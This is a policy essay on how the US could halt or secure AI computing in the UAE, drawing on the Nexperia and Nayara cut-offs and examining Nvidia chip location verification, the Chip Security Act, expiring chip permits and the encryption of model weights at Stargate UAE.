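Nexperia stopped supplying the Dongguan plant with wafers in the normal way after October 2025. It denied stopping shipments altogether, saying that it was selling wafers directly to customers, and estimated that Dongguan had enough stock for several months. In August 2026, Chang recalled that the unit had had orders, customers and trust but no material to process, according to *Nexperia China meldet Durchbruch nach niederländischem Lieferstopp* (任, 2026), an article on a Chinese state news site. He also claimed that the unit had shipped more than 40 billion chips in eleven months and was approaching 100% local production.

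Nexperia as a whole used to ship about 110 billion products a year. If Dongguan handled 70% of them, it would have shipped around 70 billion in eleven months, so the shipment figure for the Chinese unit is about 60% of the plant's former volume. The claim about local production also needs qualifying. In September the head of the unit told Yicai Global that its new Chinese wafers had reached only "risk production", the trial stage before full volume, in July and August, and that the main product lines would have a fully Chinese supply chain by the end of the year.

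Cutting off the wafers greatly reduced the plant's output for most of a year, and people in the industry think competitors took some of its customers. The cutoff did not bring the managers back under Nijmegen's control. It also gave Chinese wafer makers a large new customer, much as the American rule of 2022 had done for Chinese toolmakers.

The second cut was much faster. At 7:02 p.m. on March 3, 2026, headquarters disabled the office accounts of every employee in China, shutting them out of Office 365 and SAP, the software that turned some orders into production jobs (Gasgoo, *Nexperia China Operations Disrupted, Control Dispute Further Escalates*, 2026). The Chinese unit said most operations had resumed by March 6 (Wang, Howe and Sterling, Reuters). Headquarters replied that it had locked no manufacturing systems and that the Chinese staff had fixed any side effects within hours. The two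 sides disagreed about who was to blame, but by either account the plant recovered within three days.

The plant recovered because its managers had prepared. Since late 2025 they had introduced their own email addresses, taken hard disks out of company laptops and moved more than 100 computers and other devices needed for production onto a separate network, according to the parent's statement of March 9 (Nexperia (2026)). Headquarters would probably have done more damage if it had disabled the accounts in October, before these preparations. But the packaging machines and the people who knew how to run them would still have been in Dongguan.

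By late 2026 Nexperia had effectively split in two. The European company's revenue was growing again, reaching $389 million in the third quarter, up 9.3% on the second (Nieuws.nl's *Nexperia ziet omzet verder groeien na breuk met Chinese tak* (2026)), and it was adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. It could not get financial data from its Chinese subsidiaries, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response* (2026), and it was suing Wingtech, the Chinese unit and Zhang for an estimated $2 billion (Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026)). On November 11 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing the business. According to Wingtech, most of the obligations carry fines, up to 300 million euros in total (Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026)). Wingtech said that it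 would appeal and that the ruling had no legal effect in China.

### Microsoft and the Indian refinery

In India, a foreign company's action took effect much more quickly. On July 18, 2025, the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, which runs a large oil refinery at Vadinar, on the west coast, and is 49% owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft. Four days later, Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara, and employees lost their Outlook email and Teams.

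Microsoft could lock Nayara's email accounts from anywhere, without the agreement of anyone in Vadinar, because the mailboxes were on its own servers and it held the administrator credentials. Nayara's managers had good reason to resist, but their control of the site, the payroll and the bank accounts did not let them restore Outlook. They moved to an Indian email provider.

Nayara then went to the Delhi High Court, arguing that Microsoft was withholding data and software Nayara had paid for, on the basis of European rules that did not bind an Indian company. Microsoft restored the service by July 30, about two days after Nayara announced the filing and before the court ruled on the merits. The filing may not have been the only reason, but Microsoft has a large business in India, which an Indian judge could have disrupted. The cut-off had taken effect immediately and lasted about eight days.

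It was also narrower than it sounds. Microsoft stopped its own service, while the refinery, whose staff worked for Nayara, went on refining oil.

### Who holds the credentials and who pays the staff

Microsoft's legal position in India was no stronger than that of Nexperia's Nijmegen headquarters in Dongguan, and arguably weaker, since Nexperia owned the companies it was trying to direct. In practice, however, Microsoft had administrator access to the service it wanted to stop, and its own employees could stop it. Nexperia's headquarters wanted to direct machines run by people whom somebody else paid. When it used its administrator access in March 2026, the accounts stopped working immediately, as Nayara's had, but the plant kept running because its machines no longer depended on them.

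An AI cluster resembles both Microsoft's mail service and Nexperia's plant in China. Like the mail service, it does nothing useful without software, and someone on another continent who holds the top-level credentials can stop every job. But Nayara had no physical access to Microsoft's servers, whereas Stargate UAE's servers are in G42's buildings, where local staff can get to them.

The analogy is imperfect, partly because neither order came from Washington and neither site was an AI cluster, although a US rule of September 29, 2025, which extended export restrictions to companies owned by listed firms such as Wingtech, did add to the pressure on Nexperia. Wingtech also owned Nexperia, so the managers in Dongguan could say that they were being loyal to the owner, which an OpenAI employee in Abu Dhabi who defied San Francisco could hardly say. Dongguan needed a steady stream of wafers from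 Europe, while a cluster's main daily input is electricity, which the host provides. A seized cluster might therefore be easier to keep running than a chip-packaging plant, at least until parts began to fail. Replacing those parts would be harder for the UAE, which has no domestic equivalent of Nvidia, than finding new wafer suppliers at home would be for China.

At a campus run by an American cloud company whose engineers in the United States hold the credentials, a halt order should work within minutes or hours, as it did for Nayara's email, without any Emirati's consent. But the company may well operate through a subsidiary with an Emirati license, a local bank account and local employees. If the subsidiary's staff can create administrator accounts or move machines to another network, they could do under government pressure what Nexperia's managers in Dongguan did. The company can make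 this harder by letting only staff outside the country grant access and by treating an unexplained change of network as an emergency. Nexperia's headquarters in Nijmegen let its Chinese unit build a separate system for months before disabling the accounts.

The company would also have to keep the cluster off. An Emirati court or minister could order it to restore service, and the company, like Microsoft in India, might have other business in the country to protect. Eight days might be enough to delete or lock the weights from a dangerous training run, but it would not determine who got the chips.

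If G42 ran the campus itself, it could ignore a US order much as Nexperia's plant in Dongguan ignored instructions from headquarters in Nijmegen. G42 would hold the credentials, pay the technicians and bank in the UAE, and the country's national security adviser controls the company. American suppliers could cut off the software they host, but that might disrupt the campus for only a few days if G42 had prepared.

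The US requirement that G42 become an American company would give Washington a better legal claim, but not necessarily control of the computers. A Dutch company owned the Dongguan plant throughout the dispute, and Aramco obeyed Saudi orders in 1973 despite its American owners. A halt order would quickly stop a locally run campus only if someone outside the UAE held credentials that could shut down the machines and that G42's engineers could not override.

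## Locating and disabling Nvidia chips from a distance

A lock inside the chips is one control that G42's engineers might be unable to override. Nvidia designs most of the accelerators bound for Abu Dhabi, and as a California company it would have to obey an order from the US government. If Nvidia could switch the chips off over the internet, it would matter much less who held the logins or paid the technicians.

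When Chinese officials questioned the security of Nvidia's chips in the summer of 2025, the company replied that they had no kill switches or back doors (hidden ways in for an outsider) and that adding either would be a mistake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Congress has since come close to requiring some kind of tracking for exported AI chips, but tracking a chip does not disable it.

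### Four mechanisms that are easy to mix up

*Location reporting* shows Nvidia or the US government where a chip is, without affecting how it works. An *expiring permission* is a digitally signed permit that a chip must renew regularly to keep working. A *remote off command* is a message that stops a working chip. *Withdrawal of software support* means Nvidia stops giving a customer drivers, updates and technical help. Only expiring permissions and remote off commands count as remote disablement.

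| Mechanism | In chips now abroad? | Could a software update add it? | If the host cuts the network link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location reporting | On some, where the operator runs Nvidia's monitoring software | Yes, on chips with a built-in signing key | The reports stop and the chip keeps working |
| Expiring permission | No public sign of it in training clusters | A weak version, yes; a strong one probably needs new hardware | The chip stops when its current permit runs out |
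| Remote off command | Nvidia denies it | In principle, if the operator installs the update | The command never arrives |
| Withdrawal of software support | Yes, Nvidia can do this to any customer | No update needed | The installed software keeps running |

The last column matters most for a halt order, because the host can reach the cables as easily as the power supply. A government that has decided to keep a cluster running will presumably disconnect it from California first, which makes an off command useless. While the cluster is still connected and the American operator is in charge, the operator can stop a run just as fast with its ordinary logins. An off command would therefore help only in the short interval after the host locks the operator out and before it unplugs the cables.

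If the chips need a permit that expires, by contrast, the host can't keep them running by cutting the link, because each new permit arrives over that link.

Location reporting would also alert Nvidia to a sudden loss of contact, for example if 100,000 chips in Abu Dhabi stopped reporting in the same minute, although a damaged undersea cable would look much the same at first. Withdrawing software support is the slowest of the four to take effect, because the customer already has working drivers and would be affected only when a new model needed a newer version or somebody found a serious security flaw.

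Nvidia already sells software for sharing one chip among several virtual machines. The software needs a license from a server and slows the chip down if it can't get one. This license works somewhat like an expiring permission, but a large training run doesn't need the software. A tougher version would put the check in the firmware, the low-level code that starts the chip. Nvidia could probably write such an update, but the operator would have to install it, and anyone who later seized the site would try to restore the old firmware.

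The toughest version would build the check into the chip itself. Major changes to a chip's architecture typically take two to three years, according to Transformer, so a built-in check that Nvidia began designing now would reach customers around 2029. By then the first chips at Stargate UAE would be nearing the end of their useful lives.

### How a ping shows where a chip is

Satellite navigation is a poor way to locate these chips, because the signals are too weak to get through a data center's walls and are easy to fake. The leading alternative measures how long a chip takes to reply to a message:

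1. Somebody trusted by the verifier runs a "landmark" server at a known place, for example in Dubai.
2. The server sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with a secret key that Nvidia put into the hardware, and sends it back.
4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip replied. Because the number was new, nobody can have recorded the reply in advance.
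5. The server converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

If a signal travels at speed *v* and the round trip takes time *t*, the chip can be no further away than *v* × *t* ÷ 2. Light travels about 300,000 km a second in a vacuum, so a reply that arrives in 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,500 km of the sender. Light in glass fiber travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which would put the chip within about 1,000 km. A cautious verifier would use the 1,500 km limit, because some links are faster than ordinary fiber.

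The result is an upper limit on the distance. Part of the 10 milliseconds goes on detours in the cable route and on the chip's own work in signing. If those took 4 milliseconds, a chip connected by fiber would really be within 600 km. Delays of this kind can only make a chip look further away than it is, because no signal outruns light. A smuggler can easily slow a reply down, but cannot make a chip in Shenzhen reply to Dubai within 10 milliseconds. (The smuggler could try to have something else reply in its place, which is why the secrecy of the key matters so much.)

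A 10-millisecond reply from a chip to a server in Abu Dhabi would show that the chip is not in China, which is more than 2,000 km away at its nearest point, but the chip could still be in Iran, whose coast is less than 300 km away. Ruling out Iran would take a much faster reply, or replies to several servers whose ranges overlap only on the Emirati side of the Gulf.

*NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method can locate a chip only to within about 20 miles. A signal takes about a third of a millisecond to travel that distance and back through fiber. The method can't reliably tell two neighboring data centers apart, and it doesn't show who is using the chip.

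Researchers have made the method work on Nvidia's H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022. Transformer reports that their landmark servers were ordinary ones rented from Google's cloud, which suggests that a verifier could work without building its own network. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimated that a dedicated network would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. It also thought that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million and that the whole system could be ready in as little as six months.

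These sums are small by the industry's standards, but the demonstration shows only that a chip's rough location can be verified when its holder lets it reply.

### Nvidia's own monitoring software

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a product that was optional at first. It lets customers monitor the health of their chips across many sites and check cryptographically that nobody has tampered with them. It also estimates the chips' location from data that the servers report about themselves and from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

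That changed in November 2026, when Nvidia came under investigation over chips reaching China. *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, in Tom's Hardware, reported that cloud providers in the region had to join a monitoring program to become official partners. On November 30 Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence at all "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software covered more than 100,000 chips at the time. That is about half as many as the largest single AI data center reportedly held in May 2025.

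Nvidia gave no start date and did not say what would happen to a customer that refused. Voltgrid News points out that the software's signed reports (attestation) work only on Nvidia's two latest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. That excludes the H100, even though researchers had used it for their demonstration, so the limit may come from the software rather than the chip. James Petrie, a computing security specialist at the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that Nvidia's own documents show the processors already contain the necessary key.

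The new requirement would not apply to OpenAI and Oracle as operators of Stargate UAE, because they are American. It might well apply to the UAE's G42, which rents out its own computing power. Washington would then get useful, regular location data from the clusters where its other means of control are weakest, but the data would come through software that G42 ran and could stop running.

### The Chip Security Act

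Congress has been working on a legal requirement since May 2025, when Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in the House and Senate. The original text, posted by the House Select Committee on China, defined a "chip security mechanism" as any software, firmware, hardware or physical security mechanism. It gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require such mechanisms on exported AI chips.

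The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version of the Chip Security Act on March 26, 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). A week earlier, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. The legislative record in The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025) gives the committee's vote as 42 to 0, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote. The committee's vote is still the latest recorded vote on the bill as a standalone measure.

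The March text kept the broad definition and added examples, the first of which was periodic on-site audits. The full list appears in the version that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered on June 28 as an addition to the annual defense bill. A chip security mechanism could be:

- periodic audits or inventories at the site the buyer named;
- periodic statements by an American company, or another that Commerce trusts, that all the chips are accounted for;
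- ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server;
- any other method that gives Commerce significant confidence that nobody has illegally diverted the chip.

The company statements that the bill calls "attestations" are promises made by people, not cryptographic proofs produced by chips. They count only if the American company keeps continuous, secure control of the chips and of their operation, repair and disposal. OpenAI and Oracle could perhaps meet that test at Stargate UAE, in which case the bill would not require adding anything to the chips there.

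The deadlines became longer as the bill advanced. In the June version they run from the day the bill becomes law:

- 210 days for a report to Congress on which mechanisms Commerce plans to propose;
- 270 days for draft regulations;
- one year for the final rule and the first mandatory mechanisms;
- two years for a study of stronger mechanisms, repeated annually for three more years;
- up to two years after such a study for Commerce to require the stronger mechanisms, if it wants to.

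If the president signed the bill in December 2026, the basic requirement would start by December 2027, and the first stronger one might come as late as December 2030. Commerce could act sooner on both. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) compares the March text with the original and finds that the deadline for the first requirement moved from 180 days to a year, while the stronger mechanisms went from compulsory to optional. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be a surprise, so a smuggler could have time to prepare.

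The wording softened again between March and June. The March text required the final rule to make companies report to BIS whenever a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was where it should be. Under the June text, the rule "may" include this duty, and the mechanisms depend on what Commerce recommends in its own report.

For a halt order, the more important part of the bill is a list of things it does not direct Commerce to require. The list covers anything that might hinder a chip's working, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would make a chip stop outside a permitted area), and physical changes to the hardware for location verification. The list is not a ban, since the bill leaves Commerce's other export-control powers intact, and those might allow it to make a lock a condition of a license. But the bill was plainly not written to give the US government a way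 to shut chips off.

Another gap, which has had less attention, is that the bill concerns chips illegally diverted to a "destination of concern", a country under a US arms embargo or one that Commerce adds to the list. If the UAE seized a cluster and left it in place, no chip would have moved to such a destination, and neither a ping nor the rack count that David Sacks proposed would show anything wrong. Commerce could add the UAE to the list, but that would be a political decision about a seizure it already knew about.

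The main requirement also applies when a chip crosses a border or changes hands within a country, so it would apparently not reach most of the chips already installed. (Commerce could still check the location and ownership of chips exported earlier.)

In July 2026 legislators moved to put three chip measures into the annual defense bill, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By November the House speaker, Mike Johnson, saw a growing consensus for limits on chip exports (Reuters, 2026, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last obstacle, and he agreed on December 3, after House and Senate leaders had (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The Chip Security Act was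 then close to becoming law, but as of December 4 the negotiators had not released the combined text, and its final wording could still differ from Huizenga's version.

### What Nvidia told Representative Foster

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Nvidia's own engineers seem to have thought chip tracking was feasible, despite an industry group's doubts. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that company representatives had responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". He added that they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker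 Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Foster wants the bill to pass, and his is the only public account of these conversations, but it is credible. The H100 demonstration had already shown that the basic method worked, and less than three weeks after the interview Nvidia made location reporting compulsory for some customers. The association also represents many companies, some of which may find tracking much harder than Nvidia does. Its complaint that the requirements were untested was reasonable for large fleets with uncooperative owners, but "infeasible" looks wrong for ordinary location reporting on recent Nvidia chips.

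None of this concerns disabling chips, which Foster did not say Nvidia had discussed. But in 2027 he intends to introduce a bill that would require a license to operate an advanced AI chip, and someone would have to verify the license before the chip could connect. Depending on the details, the license could expire. A single check when the chip first joined a network would not affect a cluster already running, but a check repeated every month would give Washington a way to halt training that it lacks today.

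### The case against an off switch

If Nvidia could disable its chips remotely, so could anyone who stole the keys to the off switch. Banks, hospitals and armed forces in friendly countries use the same types of chip, so one theft could cause damage in many places at once. A faulty update might also shut down machines accidentally. The June text of the Chip Security Act reflects this worry by requiring the Commerce Department to study whether any stronger mechanism would introduce new vulnerabilities.

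Opponents often cite the Clipper chip. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed that telephones use an encryption chip designed by the National Security Agency, with the government keeping a copy of each chip's key so that it could listen in with legal authorization. The next year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could get around the government's access and keep the encryption. Few people wanted to buy a phone the government could tap, either, and the plan had failed by 1996.

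Nvidia could also lose sales if its chips had an off switch. At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with US export limits. Transformer suggests that the American bill to track chips added to Chinese suspicions. If a proposal to locate chips could raise suspicion, an off switch would help Huawei, which could advertise its own chips as ones that Washington cannot turn off. Washington also wants other countries to build on US technology, and they may be less willing to do so if the US government can disable it.

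Each of these points has a decent reply, though the replies work better for some mechanisms than for others. Location reporting needs neither a kill switch nor a back door, and it need not expose the data on the chip, so most of the security argument doesn't apply to it. An expiring permit is also safer than an off command, which gives no warning. An attacker who broke into the permit server could withhold new permits, but chips with three weeks left on theirs would keep working until then, which is enough time to fix most problems.

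The Clipper chip is a weak precedent for the security argument, because it gave the government access to people's conversations, while a permit need not reveal anything about the work a chip is doing. It is a better precedent for the risk of circumvention, because Blaze, who had physical access to the chip, found a way to use its encryption without giving the government access. A host state with a data centre full of locked accelerators would likewise be trying to use them without permits, and would have a far larger budget.

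As for lost sales, customers seem willing to accept many conditions when the alternative is no chips. An executive at International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence without hesitation if that helped its customers get approval. Similarly, the June text of the Act would require Commerce to consider looser export limits for chips that carry security mechanisms. Commerce could also waive the requirements if competition from foreign chips made them an undue burden.

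Chip buyers can accept location tracking much more easily than a remote off switch. A Malaysian cloud company that obeys the law loses nothing when Washington learns where its chips are. If the UAE accepted an off switch, Washington could idle tens of billions of dollars' worth of its equipment in a dispute in which the UAE believed it was right. The UAE might still agree, because Huawei has few chips to export, but it would have a strong reason to turn to another supplier as soon as one appeared.

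### Testing the mechanisms on a run in Abu Dhabi

Suppose Washington orders a halt at Stargate UAE, and the UAE refuses. G42's staff take over the control room, shut out OpenAI and Oracle, and cut the cables to the outside world while the training job is still running.

Nvidia could do very little to stop the UAE from using the chips already there, and nothing in the chips themselves would prevent it. Nvidia would stop receiving location reports, and an off command, if Nvidia had one, could not reach the machines. Nvidia could end software support immediately, but the installed drivers would keep working. It could also refuse to supply spare parts, but that would matter only as the hardware wore out.

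If the chips instead needed permits that expire, Washington could order Nvidia to stop issuing them for that site, and Nvidia's staff in California could comply without help from anyone in Abu Dhabi. The chips would stop when their current permits ran out. If permits lasted 30 days and all expired together, that would take up to 30 days, or 15 on average.

If the renewals were spread evenly over the month, the cluster would shut down gradually. A site with 100,000 chips would lose about 139 an hour, or a tenth of the total in three days and half in 15. Spare chips can cover some losses in a frontier run, and the host could move the job onto a smaller group of machines, but the host would have to keep restarting and shrinking the run.

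Thirty-day permits would expire too slowly for an emergency. One-day permits would stop the whole site within 24 hours, but they would also make it vulnerable to outages. Another attack like the Iranian strikes of 2026 could cut the cables for a day and shut down every chip on the campus, even if the two governments were on good terms. A permit is a small signed file, so a trusted official could carry it in by hand when the cables were down. That would help in a genuine outage, but I would not expect it to reassure a country at war.

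A lock of this kind would also stop everything running on the affected chips, so halting a dangerous training run could shut down a hospital's image-analysis software on the next rack. Washington could limit the damage by having Nvidia issue separate permits for each cluster. That requires knowing which chips belong to which cluster, and a ping accurate to 20 miles is too imprecise to show this. The operator's own records could show it if the operator was still keeping them.

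After the permits ran out, the UAE would still have the buildings, the power plants and the chips, but it could not start the chips. This would stop the cluster without anyone taking it over, which none of the other three mechanisms could do if the host had cut the cables. The cluster would stay off only as long as the lock held. The UAE could take the chips apart in a laboratory, with no deadline and no inspector watching, and there is no public test of how long a lock on an AI accelerator would survive that. If each chip had to be unlocked individually, unlocking 100,000 of them might not be worth the trouble, but if one discovery unlocked them all, the UAE would soon have a working cluster.

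A lock could be valuable in an emergency even if it eventually failed. If it held for three months, the frontier run would be over, the two governments would have had time to negotiate, and the company could have used the first hours to secure the weights. Attestation may be more useful for securing weights than for finding chips.

The lock is easiest to require before the chips ship, when Washington can make it a condition of sale and a buyer who refuses gets no chips. Once the chips are in G42's buildings, Nvidia needs the operator to install an update, and the host has every reason to object. Each shipment without a lock therefore adds three to five years of computing power that Nvidia cannot switch off.

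## Frontier model weights in Abu Dhabi data centers

Nvidia cannot switch off its chips in Abu Dhabi, but OpenAI could make its own models on those chips unreadable by encrypting the weights, keeping the keys in the United States and releasing them for a day at a time. This requires no new chip design or act of Congress, but it must be in place before the weights arrive. Public records don't show whether OpenAI or Microsoft has set up anything like it in the UAE.

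### What the public agreements cover

Microsoft was negotiating over model weights in Abu Dhabi before OpenAI announced its cluster there. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion partnership with G42, backed by an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement that, despite its name, is a contract between the two companies. Microsoft (2024) called the agreement binding and wrote that the companies had consulted closely with the US and UAE governments. The agreement sets standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*.

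None of that settles who may hold a frontier model's weights. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, acknowledged in May 2024 that the companies still had to work out how to protect the weights, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024). Asia Financial reported from the same interview that a second phase of the deal could include exporting the weights. No later public document seems to resolve these questions.

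The publicly known license conditions mostly concern people. Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal* (2024) reported, citing two people familiar with the deal, that a US export license Microsoft received in late 2024 required it to keep out of the facility anyone from a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, and anyone on Commerce's list of restricted parties. To get a later license, Microsoft also had to meet cybersecurity and physical security requirements, according to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025). The staffing condition is aimed at theft by China and would not exclude an Emirati technician acting on the orders of the Emirati government.

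Since July 2026 Commerce has also had fewer occasions to set such conditions. The Federal Register rule on the UAE lets Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and five other American companies receive advanced chips there without a license, and G42 has the same privilege until April 6, 2027. The rule does not mention model weights. Commerce can write security terms into a license, but these companies no longer need one. (It could still negotiate terms privately, or threaten to take a company off the list.)

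OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* doesn't mention weights either, or say whether the cluster will train models or only serve them (run finished models for users). The hints mostly suggest serving. OpenAI writes that the site could provide computing power within a 2,000-mile radius, reaching up to half the world's population, and such a radius matters for serving, not training. But the announcement also describes Stargate as OpenAI's plan for "frontier-scale compute capacity around the world", which could mean either.

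Later news also suggests that the Abu Dhabi data centers will be used more for serving finished models than for training new ones. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements there to use AI for work ranging from permits to the investments of Mubadala, a state fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*), all of which calls for finished models. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) describes a plan to break up the campus into a network of smaller, hardened sites. That layout suits serving better than training, because a frontier training run works best with all its chips close together.

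Still, the first 200 megawatts would be enough to train a model. They would power about 100,000 chips, based on the chips-per-megawatt ratio implied by Lennart Heim's estimate for the whole campus. OpenAI will most likely begin by serving models from Abu Dhabi, but the published agreements don't bar it from training one there later.

### Training leaves more at the site than serving does

To serve a model, a company copies the finished weights to the site and loads them onto the chips. It can send a smaller or older model, keep its best one at home, and delete the copy whenever it likes.

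Training, by contrast, requires the full set of weights to be at the site throughout, because the chips adjust them over and over for weeks or months. The site also has to hold checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights that let the run resume after a failure. Hardware fails often in a cluster of this size, so the software saves checkpoints frequently, and the weights are constantly moving between the chips and the storage system. Somebody could copy them during any of these transfers.

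The amounts are easy to work out. Take a model with one trillion parameters, the individual learned numbers. At two bytes each, the weights fill 2 terabytes. A checkpoint is bigger, because it includes the running averages that the training software uses to decide how far to adjust each parameter. In a common setup, it holds:

- 2 bytes per parameter for the working weights;
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of them;
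- 8 bytes for two running averages.

That makes 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 terabytes for each checkpoint. Somebody who only wants to run the model needs just the 2 terabytes of weights. The other 12 terabytes are useful for finishing the model's training, which would also require the training code and data. The cluster must be able to access those during the run too.

Much of modern training consists of having the model attempt problems and then adjusting the weights according to how well it did. As a middle option, OpenAI could generate the attempts in Abu Dhabi and adjust the weights in the United States. The checkpoints and the most valuable code would then stay in the United States, but OpenAI would have to keep sending new weights to Abu Dhabi, so the host would always have a nearly current copy in its buildings.

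Training a model abroad also puts it at risk before anyone has fully tested it, whereas a model served to the public has normally been tested first. If Washington ordered a halt because a model looked dangerous partway through training, the newest copy would be in Abu Dhabi and possibly nowhere else.

### Two terabytes through a slow line

Model weights are large compared with almost anything else that needs to leave a data center, so a company can help protect them by limiting how much data goes out.

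Stealing two terabytes (16 trillion bits) of weights over a line that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) per second would take about 4.4 hours. Large data centers have much faster lines, and at 100 gigabits per second the theft would take under three minutes. If the company allowed only one gigabyte out per day, it would take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, by which time the model would be worthless.

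| What leaves (one trillion parameters) | Size | Over a 1-gigabit line | Under a cap of 1 gigabyte a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights compressed to half a byte each | 0.5 terabytes | 1.1 hours | 500 days |
| Weights at two bytes each | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 2,000 days |
| Full training checkpoint | 14 terabytes | 31 hours | 14,000 days |

The compressed version would perform a little worse, and a thief might well accept that to get it out four times as fast.

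The cap suits training better than serving, although training exposes more. A training run has to send out little more than logs and measurements, but a serving site has to send out answers. If it serves 100 million people a day and each receives 2,000 tokens (word fragments of about four bytes), it sends out 800 gigabytes a day, so the cap would have to be at least 800 times looser. A thief who disguised the weights as a tenth of that traffic would get all 2 terabytes out in 25 days.

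A network cap works very well against a hacker in another country, who has only the network, but it is close to useless against the host state, which can send people into the data center to pull the drives out of the racks. Two terabytes fit on a single pocket-sized drive. Encryption protects the weights in that case, since a stolen drive is worthless without the key.

### Protecting weights from the owner of the building

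Most thinking about this problem goes back to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organization RAND. They listed 38 ways to attack a developer's weights and defined five levels of security, from one that stops amateurs to one that withstands the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Their recommendations included storing the weights in few places, giving few people access to them, limiting how fast data can leave, and encrypting the weights even while they are in use.

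Yusuf Mahmood, a research fellow at RAND, told Transformer in late 2024 that companies should expect weights to be "significantly harder" to secure abroad. Konstantin Pilz, a semiconductor researcher, said one reason is that American intelligence agencies are less able to detect and prevent theft there. About two months later, a US export rule on weights included security conditions for storing them abroad. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun limiting the flow of data out of the systems that hold its weights.

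All of this was mainly about thieves. A host state doesn't have to break in, because its police can enter the building lawfully and G42's technicians may already be inside.

Ordinary encryption protects files on a drive and data in a cable, but a chip has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them, and at that point an administrator could read them from memory. *Confidential computing* is meant to close this gap. The processor creates a protected area that even the machine's administrators can't look into, and decrypts the data only there. Combined with attestation, it lets a company in San Francisco decide whether a server in Abu Dhabi may use its model:

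1. The server starts in protected mode.
2. The hardware signs a statement of what it is and exactly which software it is running.
3. OpenAI's key server in the United States checks the signature and compares the software with an approved version.
4. If they match, it sends a decryption key that only the protected area can read.
5. The software decrypts the weights inside that area and starts work. It erases the key and the weights after a set time, say 24 hours, unless the key server renews permission.

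The last step makes a key revocable. OpenAI can't remove a key from a disconnected building, so the software has to discard it automatically. If G42 cut the cables, the run would continue until the permission lapsed and then stop. This resembles the expiring permits that Nvidia could in principle build into its chips, but OpenAI could do it in its own software and would be locking only its own model. As with those permits, a longer renewal period would make an accidental outage less harmful but would also delay a deliberate halt.

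Research published in 2025 found that leading secure-hardware designs could fail to keep their secrets from an attacker with physical access to the machine. Confidential computing therefore protects well against a dishonest administrator or a remote hacker, but much less well against whoever owns the building.

The host would have to attack the hardware before the software erased the key, though. After that, the chips hold no key to extract, and the host has only encrypted files that it can't read. It would have to attack quietly during a live run, in a hall where American staff might notice a missing server. This puts Washington in a much better position than a lock built into the chips would, because the host could take that lock apart at leisure after the quarrel began. A host that planned a takeover months ahead could still carry out an attack during the run.

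Two further protections help, within limits.

Vetting staff reduces the chance that someone will tamper with a server unnoticed. A company can also require two people for any work on the racks, seal the cabinets, and monitor cameras from abroad. These measures mainly provide warning. If a server goes missing or a camera stops working, OpenAI can stop renewing keys at once. The warning is useful only if someone has the authority to act on it at any hour, without first considering whether doing so will offend an investor.

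The other protection is to keep part of the model in the United States, so that no complete copy exists in Abu Dhabi. This is possible for serving, but slow, because a language model produces text one token at a time and each token would require a round trip of about 22,000 km. Light in glass fiber takes about 0.11 seconds to travel that far, so each user would get at most nine tokens a second, and fewer in practice.

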